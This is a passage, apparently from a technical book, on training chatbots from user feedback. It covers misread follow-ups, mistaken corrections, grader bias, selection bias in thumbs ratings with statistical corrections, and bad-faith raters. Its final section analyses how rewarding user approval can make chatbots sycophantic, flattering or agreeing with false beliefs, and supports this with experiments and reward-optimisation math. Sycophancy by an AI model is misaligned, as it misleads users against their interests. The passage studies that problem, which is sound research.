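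Wang and colleagues think the main problem is that a model can't distinguish a valuable surprise from noise, which they call the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". If a teacher wants shorter letters, the model could have predicted that. If she wants every letter to mention the allergy form, that might be a rule at her school or a personal whim. Their system groups similar complaints and has the model predict the rules without seeing the feedback. If the predictions are close, the system trains an add-on to the model directly. If they are far off, or direct training fails a check, it trains a critic that suggests revisions to a draft, and the original model determines how to use them.

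This method beat the untrained models in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. It also beat the alternatives on real WildChat conversations, as graded by a reward model. But the system learns most cautiously from feedback that the model would not have predicted, even though the model could learn the most from it.

### Whether the follow-up reveals a fault

These methods work best if the user's message shows what the earlier reply should have been, but often it doesn't. The teacher might have been happy with the letter and written, "Now translate it into Polish." If a detector mistakes this for a complaint, the rewritten reply will be a Polish letter, and training will teach the chatbot to answer English requests in Polish. New requests make up more than half of all follow-ups in WildChat, so even a low error rate would produce many such pairs. *Reading Between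 the Lines* (2025), which classifies software developers' messages to a coding assistant, includes rules for distinguishing plain new tasks from complaints.

Self-distillation is partly protected against learning from follow-up messages that aren't feedback. When Kleine Buening and colleagues followed a draft email with "What is 27*4?", $A_i$ stayed close to zero for every token, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the question. They show the same for other unrelated messages. A request to translate the email is harder to handle because it concerns the reply. With that request in the prompt, the model might well treat every English word as a mistake.

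A similar problem arises when users change their minds. If the teacher decides to send the letter to her colleagues instead of the parents, the original wasn't wrong when the chatbot wrote it. One of Jin and colleagues' examples of feedback is a user who asked for "a 2000 word essay" and later complained, "i said 2000 + word". *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that leading models do worse when a request changes over several turns, partly because they keep following instructions that the user has dropped. The paper also uses self-distillation, but the version of the model that acts as teacher sees only the current instructions, written as a single request, while the version being trained sees the whole conversation. Training therefore improves the reply after the change without penalising the one before it.

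Some complaints are justified but apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model labelled only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations as something that would improve the reply for everyone asking the same question, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of the labels they checked. Jin and colleagues' user profiles are one solution, since the model can learn to suggest vegan recipes only to people whose profiles indicate that they want them.

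The teacher could also be wrong. Suppose the letter refers to "the children's lunches" and she writes, "It's childrens', they're plural." A rewrite that does as she asks introduces an error, and so does self-distillation if the model follows her correction. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on short factual questions, models were swayed almost entirely by the answer the user stated rather than by the objection itself. Wrong corrections may therefore do the most harm when they supply an answer, even though correct ones of that kind are the most useful feedback.

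This would be hard to train away. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to a user's false claim is part of the general process by which models revise their answers when given new information. They warn that reducing this deference may also weaken the general process, and self-distillation depends on that process. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that how much a model can write before it answers affects whether a challenge makes it abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one, and that a bare challenge can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason. Self-distillation gives it no such room, because the model only recalculates the probabilities of tokens in the old reply.

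Removing the mistaken corrections from the log might not be enough. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. A company also can't rely on the chatbot's reaction to identify justified complaints. *Reading Between the Lines* treats an apology from the assistant as strong evidence that the user was dissatisfied, which is reasonable, but chatbots also apologise to people who are wrong.

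Finally, the teacher might ask whether one adult is enough for 30 eight-year-olds. The chatbot says no, and she answers, "I wanted you to back me up." Her dissatisfaction is genuine and her request is clear, but the reply she wants would be worse. Jin and colleagues guard against this by telling the model to keep its rewrites safe and ethical whatever the user suggests, and by discarding rewrites that the reward model scores lower. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant signals from harmful ones. Their method can also make a model less flattering, however. One of their simulated users disliked empty praise, and the model learned to give less of it.

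### Improvement and compliance look alike to a grader

Reward model scores may not show whether training has improved a model's replies or only made them more compliant. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without access to the user's complaint. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, the reward model preferred the reply written with the complaint 48% of the time when the complaint was included in its own input, but only 19% of the time when it was left out. For WildChat, the figures were 44% and 9%. A reward model given the complaint may reward a reply for doing what the user asked, even if the user was wrong. Without the complaint, it may penalise a real correction as unrequested.

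Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the graders for the poor reputation of user feedback. They compared replies written with and without feedback, in cases where only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which reply was better, without showing it the feedback. For the planted errors, it chose the corrected reply 81% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both replies, but only 55% when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had. The researchers knew what the errors were, so this is good evidence that graders miss real corrections, especially of errors that a strong model couldn't find by itself. Replies written without feedback tended to have more changes of style, which the grader seems to have favored.

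In real conversations, the grader chose the supposedly corrected reply only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. These numbers are much harder to interpret because nobody knew whether the users' complaints were right. A reply counted as corrected if a model judged that it did what the user asked. If a user wrongly asked for "childrens'" in a letter, a reply that complied would count as corrected, and a grader that preferred "children's" would be marked wrong. Human annotators also often disagreed with the model about which replies were corrected. Their agreement with it was 0.24 for real conversations and 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

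The most impressive results for self-distillation have the same weakness. After Qwen3-4B learned from 200 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the grader preferred its replies to the original model's more than 95% of the time. The grader was the same model that had simulated the user, and it was instructed to judge only style and ignore correctness.

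## Who gives feedback and how that distorts what is learned

A company can learn only from the users who react, and they may differ from those who don't. Suppose an airline's chatbot sends a million replies in a month and 80% of them are good. Travellers rate 1% of the good replies and 5% of the bad ones, because people are more likely to leave a rating when a wrong answer annoys them. The airline collects 8,000 thumbs-ups and 10,000 thumbs-downs, so only 44% of its ratings are positive, even though everyone rated honestly. Collecting more ratings won't correct this, since ten million replies would give the same 44%.

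Statisticians call such ratings *missing not at random*. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, set out the standard definitions, which carry over to chatbots. Let $y$ be 1 if a reply satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't, let $R$ be 1 if the user rated it, and let $x$ be everything the company has recorded about the user and the conversation. Ratings are missing completely at random if $R$ depends on neither $x$ nor $y$. They are missing at random if

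$$P(R = 1 \mid x, y) = P(R = 1 \mid x),$$

so that satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same records are equally likely to rate. If the two sides differ, the ratings are missing not at random. A company can ignore the missing ratings in the first two cases, provided its reward model takes $x$ into account. In the last case, a reward model fitted to the ratings will be wrong however much data it has.

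### Four ways people drop out of the data

Only people who use a product can rate it. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Its early users were disproportionately male, though the gap has since narrowed dramatically. A chatbot trained on its first users' reactions may therefore suit later users less well.

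Some users rate far more often than others. Suppose a tenth of the airline's customers belong to its frequent-flyer programme, and each member gives ten times as many ratings as any other customer. Members then supply 53% of the ratings. Suppose also that 80% of members, but only 30% of other customers, prefer detailed replies to short ones. Then 56% of the ratings favour detailed replies, although only 35% of customers prefer them.

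The same person also rates at some moments and not at others. Meta's users, for example, gave hearts mostly in farewells and companionship. A thumbs rating usually comes before the user has tried the advice, and ChatGPT's users could not change a rating once they had submitted it, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024). Users who later found that the advice was wrong therefore could not correct their ratings.

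Finally, the log has no new feedback from people who have stopped using the chatbot. If 60 of 100 customers are satisfied and half of the other 40 leave, the share of customers who are satisfied rises from 60% to 75%, even though the replies are no better. Training on the next month's log would adapt the chatbot further to the people who already liked it.

### When selection changes which reply wins

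An airline that only wants to know whether its chatbot improved since last month may not mind that the figure is too low. For training, it matters whether the better reply still gets the higher score. Let $q$ be the share of users a reply satisfies, and let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the probabilities that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user rate it. Then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-ups}}{\text{thumbs-downs}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{p_+}{p_-}.$$

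In the airline's case, the true odds are 4 and the ratio of the rating rates is 0.2, so the observed odds are 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 44%. If the ratio is 0.2 for every reply, all the odds shrink by the same factor and the replies keep their order. If the company also uses the logarithm of the odds as its reward, the KL-penalised policy doesn't change, because every reply's reward shifts by the same constant, $\log 0.2$, which cancels.

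The ratio probably varies between replies, though. Suppose a traveller asks about a refund. Reply A states the rules in two dry sentences. Reply B sympathises and wishes her a better trip next time, but leaves out the deadline for claims. Satisfied users are more likely to thank a chatbot that was warm to them.

| | Users satisfied | Rating rate if satisfied | Rating rate if not | Thumbs-ups per 100,000 replies | Thumbs-downs per 100,000 replies | Positive ratings |
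|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 80% | 0.5% | 2% | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Reply B | 70% | 2% | 2% | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |

A reward model fitted to these ratings will score B higher, and a policy trained on those scores will become warmer and less useful. The error comes entirely from which users rated each reply. Their ratings were honest, and they had not been flattered into approving of a bad answer.

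Filtered imitation, which copies the replies that users liked, is even more fragile. If the old chatbot sent A and B equally often, the new one will send B 78% of the time, because B has 3.5 times as many thumbs-ups. Filtered imitation can favor the worse reply even when the ratio between satisfied and dissatisfied users' rating rates is the same for both replies. Suppose 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users rate A, while 2% and 10% rate B. A still has the higher share of positive ratings, 44% to 32%, but B collects more thumbs-ups, so the new chatbot sends B 64% of the time. Counting every unrated reply as a 0, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, has the same weakness.

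### What is known about raters

The best evidence that people's opinions affect whether they rate something comes from music. In 2006 Marlin and colleagues asked listeners to Yahoo's LaunchCast radio how often they rated songs. Among the 5,400 listeners in their main analysis, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Each listener then rated ten randomly chosen songs, and four- and five-star scores were far less common among these ratings than among those the same people had given by choice.

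Part of that difference arose because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked. The roughly 1,700 ratings that appeared in both sets agreed well, so listeners hadn't simply changed their minds. The participants had volunteered by clicking a link, so even the ratings of randomly chosen songs came from a self-selected group.

Chatbot ratings can be too negative, whereas the music ratings were too favourable. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) studied BlenderBot 3, which Meta had opened to adults in the United States. Of the users who agreed to share their conversations, 31% gave at least one reply a thumbs up or down, and these users rated about 4% of the chatbot's replies in total. Only 48% of their ratings were positive, whereas crowdworkers judged 83% of a sample of all the replies to be good.

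The counts imply that users rated about 3% of the replies the crowdworkers would have called good and 7% of the bad ones. This selection explains less than half of the gap. If the users who rated replies had always agreed with the crowdworkers, 68% of their ratings would have been positive. The remaining 20 points come from disagreement, since the crowdworkers approved of about half the replies that users disliked. The users may have noticed faults that an outsider would miss, or they may have been unfair, and correcting for who rated can't show which.

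There is very little data on who rates chatbots. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak. The kinds of feedback people gave differed little between demographic groups, except that written comments varied by region. Of the 78 respondents who had never given feedback and explained why, 35% hadn't known they could.

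The survey can't show how raters differ from users in general, because Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had given feedback, and 84% of their respondents had. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, and all the answers were self-reported. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that users of Google's coding assistant rated only 0.6% of replies, but it doesn't compare the raters with everyone else. Apart from Anthropic's data on thumbs ratings, which the next chapter covers, little published evidence shows how rating varies with the task, and hardly any shows how it varies with the user's mood. A company with a large log could easily measure how rating varies with at least the task and frequency of use.

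### Corrections from surveys and recommender systems

Pollsters and film-recommendation services faced missing answers long before chatbots did. One of their remedies is *inverse-propensity weighting*, which an earlier chapter applied to the logging policy's choices. Here the propensity $p_i$ is the probability that a user would rate reply $i$, and each rating counts as $1/p_i$ ratings:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{rated}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

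Each of the airline's thumbs-ups represents 100 satisfied users, and each thumbs-down represents 20 dissatisfied ones. Weighting the ratings this way gives 800,000 satisfied users and 200,000 dissatisfied ones, which is the correct satisfaction rate of 80%.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) showed that a plain average, without such weights, can make worse predictions look better. They made two sets of film predictions by altering true ratings. In the first set, they changed some one-star ratings to five stars, and in the second, they changed the same number of four-star ratings to five. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. They then revealed about 5% of the true ratings, mostly high ones. The plain average over those ratings put the errors at 0.011 and 0.173, so the first set looked better. Weighting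 recovered both true errors almost exactly.

Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities because they had chosen them. The method requires every reply to have some chance of being rated and the propensities to be correct. The airline can count how often people rate replies about refunds, but not how often satisfied people rate, because it doesn't know which silent users were satisfied. Small propensities also make the estimate unstable, as they do when a company weights by the logging policy.

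*Post-stratification* is simpler. The company divides users or conversations into groups, averages the ratings within each group, and weights each average by the group's true size. In the frequent-flyer example, it would give members' preference for detail a weight of 10% instead of 53%, which lowers the estimate from 56% to 35%. This works only if, within each group, the people who rate are like the people who don't. If dissatisfied members rate more often than satisfied ones, the average for members will be too low, and weighting by group size won't correct it.

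*Selection models* drop that requirement and estimate satisfaction and the decision to rate together. The economist James Heckman proposed the classic version. Guo, Kong and Liu (2025) note in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* that it depends heavily on the assumption that the unobserved influences are normally distributed. The estimate is more trustworthy if something changes how often people rate without changing their satisfaction, such as a rating button whose size the company varies at random. Marlin and colleagues used a simpler model in which the chance of rating a song depended on the score the listener would give it. It predicted the ratings of randomly chosen songs significantly better than a model that ignored the missing ratings.

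The *doubly robust* estimate, which an earlier chapter used to judge a new policy, can also correct a reward model's predictions with weighted ratings. It still needs either the predictions or the propensities (the estimated probabilities that a reply gets rated) to be right. When users choose whether to give a thumbs up or down, both can easily be wrong because satisfaction affects whether they rate. A reward model fitted to the ratings learns the raters' bias, and propensities estimated from the text of a reply leave out that effect.

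Wang and colleagues, who modelled the copying of replies, compared such corrections on three preference datasets with simulated feedback, measuring how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained. With no correction, which means treating every silent user as dissatisfied, the reward model explained 12%, 15% and 55%. Inverse-propensity weighting explained 6%, 15% and 59%, and the doubly robust method 10%, 23% and 50%, so neither was reliably better. Their own method, which allows for satisfied users who stay silent, explained 31%, 52% and 79%. They also varied the share of satisfied users who react, but never set it below 10%, which is far above the rate of thumbs ratings on most chatbots.

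Guo and colleagues need less information, assuming only that everyone's chance of rating is above some known minimum. They then choose the average that does best in the worst case. This is useful for course evaluations, where most students may respond. But with a minimum of 0.5%, the airline's 18,000 ratings would still be compatible with anything from 0.8% to 99% of the replies being good.

### Estimating quality from thumbs alone

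Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to estimate a chatbot's quality without judging any individual reply. Their method, developed at Cisco, first groups conversations by topic. For each topic $c$ it uses three counts: $n_c$ replies, $m_c$ ratings and $y_c$ thumbs-ups. It has to estimate the share of good replies $q_c$ and the two rating rates, which should satisfy

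$$\frac{m_c}{n_c} \approx q_c\, p_{+,c} + (1-q_c)\, p_{-,c}, \qquad \frac{y_c}{n_c} \approx q_c\, p_{+,c}.$$

These two equations have three unknowns, so many solutions fit the airline's ratings equally well. The chatbot could be giving good answers 80% of the time, with users rating 1% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. It could also be giving good answers 40% of the time, with users rating 2% of the good answers and about 1.7% of the bad ones. Collecting more feedback of this kind would not distinguish between these cases.

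Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add outside knowledge as *priors*, probability distributions that express what an analyst expects before seeing the data. They expect satisfied users to rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users to rate about 2.5 times as often, with a wide margin around both numbers. The priors include no expectation about quality itself. For topics with few ratings, the model also uses information from other topics. It then averages the topics' estimated quality, weighting each topic by how common it is.

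They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four AI replies each, scored by GPT-4 from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 replies and counted those scoring at least 7 as good, which was 62.5% of them. The grouping program could not assign almost half the replies to a topic, so they dropped those and kept 10,232 replies in 18 topics. The users were simulated. Satisfied users had a 2% to 12% chance of rating a reply, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were more likely to rate by a factor that also varied by topic. The table shows the error of each estimate, in percentage points, as the largest possible factor increased.

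| Largest factor for dissatisfied users | Plain average | Weighting by topic | Full model, weak priors | Full model, informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The informed model's estimates were off by 4 to 13 points. The abstract reports errors of 25 to 43 points for the plain average, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5. When satisfaction had no effect on rating, the plain average was more accurate, because the informed model corrected for a bias that didn't exist. Without the informed priors, the model was almost as bad as the plain average, and sometimes worse. Weighting by topic failed because it corrected only for differences in how often each topic was rated.

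In 50 further simulations with a largest factor of 10, the informed model's 95% interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 percentage points wide. In the main test, the interval ran from 38% to 72%, so the company couldn't have told whether most of its replies were good.

The test also favoured the informed model, because its expected rating rate of 7% is exactly the average of the range from which the simulator drew. A real company sees only thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs per reply, not the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave them. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating those rates by assuming that about half of all replies are good. The airline has 1.25 times as many thumbs-downs as thumbs-ups, so it would assume that dissatisfied travellers are 1.25 times as likely to rate. Multiplying its observed odds of 0.8 by 1.25 gives odds of 1, or 50% good.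 The shortcut gives 50% for any set of ratings because that figure is its starting assumption.

Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the assumption does little harm, since their priors are wide enough to cover any average quality from 30% to 70%. But that interval is much of the range a company would want to narrow down. In their test, the true average was 62.5%, fairly close to half.

They also cite a real deployment in which the plain average was 34% and the "recovered" true quality was 83%. These figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi wrote with another colleague, and the paper describes no independent check of the 83%. The simulations are good evidence that ratings alone can't reveal average quality, but much weaker evidence that the proposed correction would work on a real log.

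Even a perfect version of this method wouldn't fix the refund example, because it groups conversations by what the user asked. Replies A and B fall under the same topic and share its rating rates, so the method could correct the topic's average and still leave the warm reply rated higher.

### Ratings in bad faith

Some users give ratings they don't mean. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, call these users trolls and honest users helpers. To test ways of finding trolls, they took sentences that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each invented user. Half the users were helpers, and the rest mislabelled their sentences in various ways.

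The filters first train a classifier on part of the data and use it to predict the labels in the rest. One filter removes every label that differs from the prediction. Another removes all of a user's labels if too many of them do, because a troll usually misbehaves more than once. Ju and colleagues got the best results by combining the two.

| Users in the training data | No filter | Remove single labels | Remove whole users | Both |
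|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Half are trolls who reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| Half submit only unsafe text and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

The percentages are the final classifier's error rates. The filters increased the error in the last row because these trolls' labels agreed with one another. The classifier learned from those labels, and the filters then discarded honest ones. People who coordinate their ratings could have a similar effect on a chatbot.

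Xu and colleagues applied the method of removing whole users to real thumbs ratings of BlenderBot 3's replies. A reward model trained on the raw ratings agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of replies, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. Training instead on 22,928 crowdworker labels, about a quarter of the number of thumbs ratings, raised agreement to 88.8%, and adding the filtered ratings to those labels raised it to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also supplied the test labels, which favours a model trained on their judgements.

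The thumbs ratings were more useful for training the chatbot when a reward model fitted to them also labelled the unrated replies. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a small version, training directly on the rated replies raised the share of new replies that their default reward model classified as good from 83.3% to 85.1%. Training on all the logged replies, labelled by the reward model fitted to the thumbs ratings, raised it to 89.5%. The final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, also learned from crowdworkers' labels. Evaluators judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, so real conversations can improve a chatbot if paid people check what it learns from them.

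People who abuse a chatbot can still rate it honestly. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. In these conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users liked and 36% of those that users marked as off topic. In other conversations, the figures were 92% and 39%. Discarding everything from abusive users would therefore lose many sincere ratings.

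A filter that flags disagreement with the majority can also flag honest users with unusual needs. A pilot who keeps marking down answers about baggage rules that other travellers accept may be a troll, or she may be the only rater who knows the rules. Removing her ratings makes the data more consistent and increases the majority's influence on the chatbot.

### Asking at random

The most direct remedy is to choose replies at random and ask users to rate them. *Self-Sampling Training and Evaluation for the Accuracy-Bias Tradeoff in Recommendation* (2023) divides corrections for recommender systems into those that use some randomly collected data and those that rely on assumptions about how the bias arose. Chatbot companies can already collect such data. Chai asks its users to rate 5% of replies, and ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and asks which is better, though Cooper and Zafiroglu don't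 say how it chooses when to do this.

Suppose the airline asks for a rating on 10,000 randomly chosen replies. Satisfied travellers answer 20% of the time and dissatisfied ones 30%, which gives 1,600 thumbs-ups and 600 thumbs-downs. The ratings are then 73% positive, much closer to the true satisfaction rate of 80% than the 44% from voluntary ratings. Asking helps because it brings the two response rates closer together.

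It doesn't make them equal, and most people still ignore the question. The share of good replies could be anywhere from 16%, if all the travellers who didn't answer were dissatisfied, to 94%, if they were all satisfied. The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't answer, so a 90% response rate would narrow it to 10 points.

The airline can check whether non-response matters by making a random subset of the requests harder to ignore. If 40% of satisfied and 45% of dissatisfied travellers answer those, the positive share rises to 78%. A rise like this means that the people who ignored the gentler request were happier than those who answered it. Harder-to-ignore requests can also make the answers less reliable, because people who can't dismiss a question may tap anything to get rid of it.

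A small random sample can also correct a large voluntary one. If the airline learns from the random sample that about 80% of replies are good, it can infer that its 8,000 thumbs-ups came from 800,000 satisfied users and its 10,000 thumbs-downs from 200,000 dissatisfied ones. This gives the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings, which Morandi and Viswanathan had to assume. To restore reply A's lead over reply B, the airline would need to sample warm and dry replies separately, with roughly 300 answers about each. Showing both replies to the same traveller and asking which is better would be even more efficient, because her mood and her willingness to answer affect both equally.

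These requests don't reach customers who closed the chat before the question appeared, or who stopped using the chatbot last month. The airline could write to a random sample of them, but people who have stopped using a service have little reason to answer questions about it.

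## How rewarding approval can produce sycophancy

Even if every traveller rated every reply, so that the ratings represented all of the airline's customers, its chatbot could still learn to tell people what they want to hear. A reply can please someone without helping them. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The argument that training on approval produces it has four premises:

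1. Users approve of agreement more than its value to them warrants.
2. A reward fitted to their ratings inherits this preference.
3. Optimising the reward amplifies it.
4. Other training signals may fail to hold it back.

Suppose a woman is about to spend her savings on a food truck and asks a chatbot to check her budget, which leaves out insurance. The chatbot can praise the plan or point out the omission. Praise would be nicer to read, but she could lose the business if she isn't insured.

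### Whether people overrate agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on how people rate sycophantic advice and how it affects them. Two of the three had appeared in a 2025 preprint of the same title. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

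The table shows the estimated effect of sycophantic advice, compared with critical advice, on seven-point scales.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
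| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Many called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", apparently without realising that it was flattering them. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to their judgements, which suggests that the endorsement itself influenced them.

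These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The difference in perceived quality was only about half a point in the real conversations.

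Thumbs ratings from a deployed chatbot provide similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The study used a Claude model to check for three risks: that the chatbot could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory; replace the user's moral judgement; or take over personal actions, such as writing break-up messages. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall.

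The model also flagged conversations with signs that the harm had already happened. Where users had replaced their own judgement or acted against their values, the share of thumbs-ups was well below average. This is unsurprising, because the model often identified these cases from users' expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". But the share was still above average where users had come to believe something false, since people can mark a reply down for misleading them only if they find out that it did.

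Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who ask a chatbot to write their love letters may give high ratings whatever it writes. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and users chose whether to give one. The three risks also cover more than sycophancy, because although sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs, the risk to actions came mostly from Claude writing complete scripts for people. The higher ratings could even reflect a lasting wish to hand over some decisions, in which case approval wouldn't be a mistake.

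The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose during the year, though it stayed below 10%, and conversations about the most affected topics became more common. This is possibly because fewer people press thumbs-down over simple failures as models improve, so emotional conversations make up more of the feedback. A reward model fitted to recent ratings would then depend more on the conversations in which approval is least trustworthy.

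### Whether the reward inherits the preference

If 90% of people in the food-truck owner's position would approve of the praise and 70% would approve of the correction, an accurate reward model gives the two replies 0.9 and 0.7. More data or a larger model won't remove the difference, because the reward model is correctly predicting what users will do. (Unequal rating rates, as in the refund example, can widen it.)

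The early evidence came from people paid to compare replies. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed preference data that Anthropic had collected for training. Whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people would prefer. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one, and reward models trained on their choices sometimes scored the sycophantic reply higher too.

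Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model learned from comparisons will favour agreement. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare replies that agree with it against replies that correct it. If $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that raters prefer an agreeing reply $y_1$ to a correcting reply $y_0$, the average log-odds of agreement winning is

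$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

With unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the preferences exactly, replies that agree with the user get a higher average reward if and only if $B$ is positive.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correction. Suppose 60% of raters prefer each of nine agreeing replies to the correction, but only 1% prefer a tenth because it is so absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average. Strong reactions against the worst flattery can therefore protect a reward model to some extent, but a thumbs-down doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one reply to another.

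Reward models seem to inherit the preference only partly. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer or objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, but favoured the correcting replies on most.

Anthropic's own reward model was roughly neutral towards risky replies in a harder test. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement or confirm a doubtful claim, and generated 32 replies to each. They used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the reply that the reward model scores highest. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected replies with one of the three risks neither rose nor fell substantially. For comparison, they simulated two extreme reward models,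 one that chose a risky reply whenever one was available and one that always avoided them.

This result is evidence that a reward model based on human preferences need not favour such replies. It is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings, because Anthropic trained this reward model to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Sharma and colleagues note that it lacked the strong preference that raw user feedback would suggest. The model that classified the replies was also inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect.

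Ratings from users may encourage sycophancy more than ratings from paid annotators do. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a food truck budget that leaves out insurance. An annotator who knows that food trucks need insurance can see the fault, but the user has already overlooked it once. If she prefers replies that match her own beliefs, she will favour one that praises the budget. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They haven't tested this, but nearly all thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt.

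A reward can increase sycophancy without directly favouring agreement. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested models on the same questions with and without a statement of the user's wrong belief, and counted how often adding the belief changed a right answer to a wrong one. As its title indicates, training for warmth can make this more common. Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot more cheerful, so a company that rewards a pleasant tone could also get more agreement with false claims.

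### How optimisation amplifies a small advantage

Under the KL-penalised optimum from an earlier chapter, each reply's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times $e^{r/\beta}$. If the only possible replies are the praise and the correction, dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{praise})}{\pi^*(\text{correction})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{praise})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correction})}\; e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

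where $\Delta$ is the reward advantage of the praise. Suppose the reference model praises the budget 20% of the time, so the odds are 0.25. With an advantage of 0.2 and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The new odds are 1.85, so the chatbot now praises the budget 65% of the time.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of praise after training |
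|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

Most users approve of the correction too. If everyone who approves of the correction also approves of the praise, only 20 in 100 users approve of only the praise. But as the penalty weakens, training moves the policy towards always sending the reply with the higher reward, rather than sending each reply in proportion to its approval.

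Real chatbots can write many agreeing and correcting replies with different rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that the probability of agreement then changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

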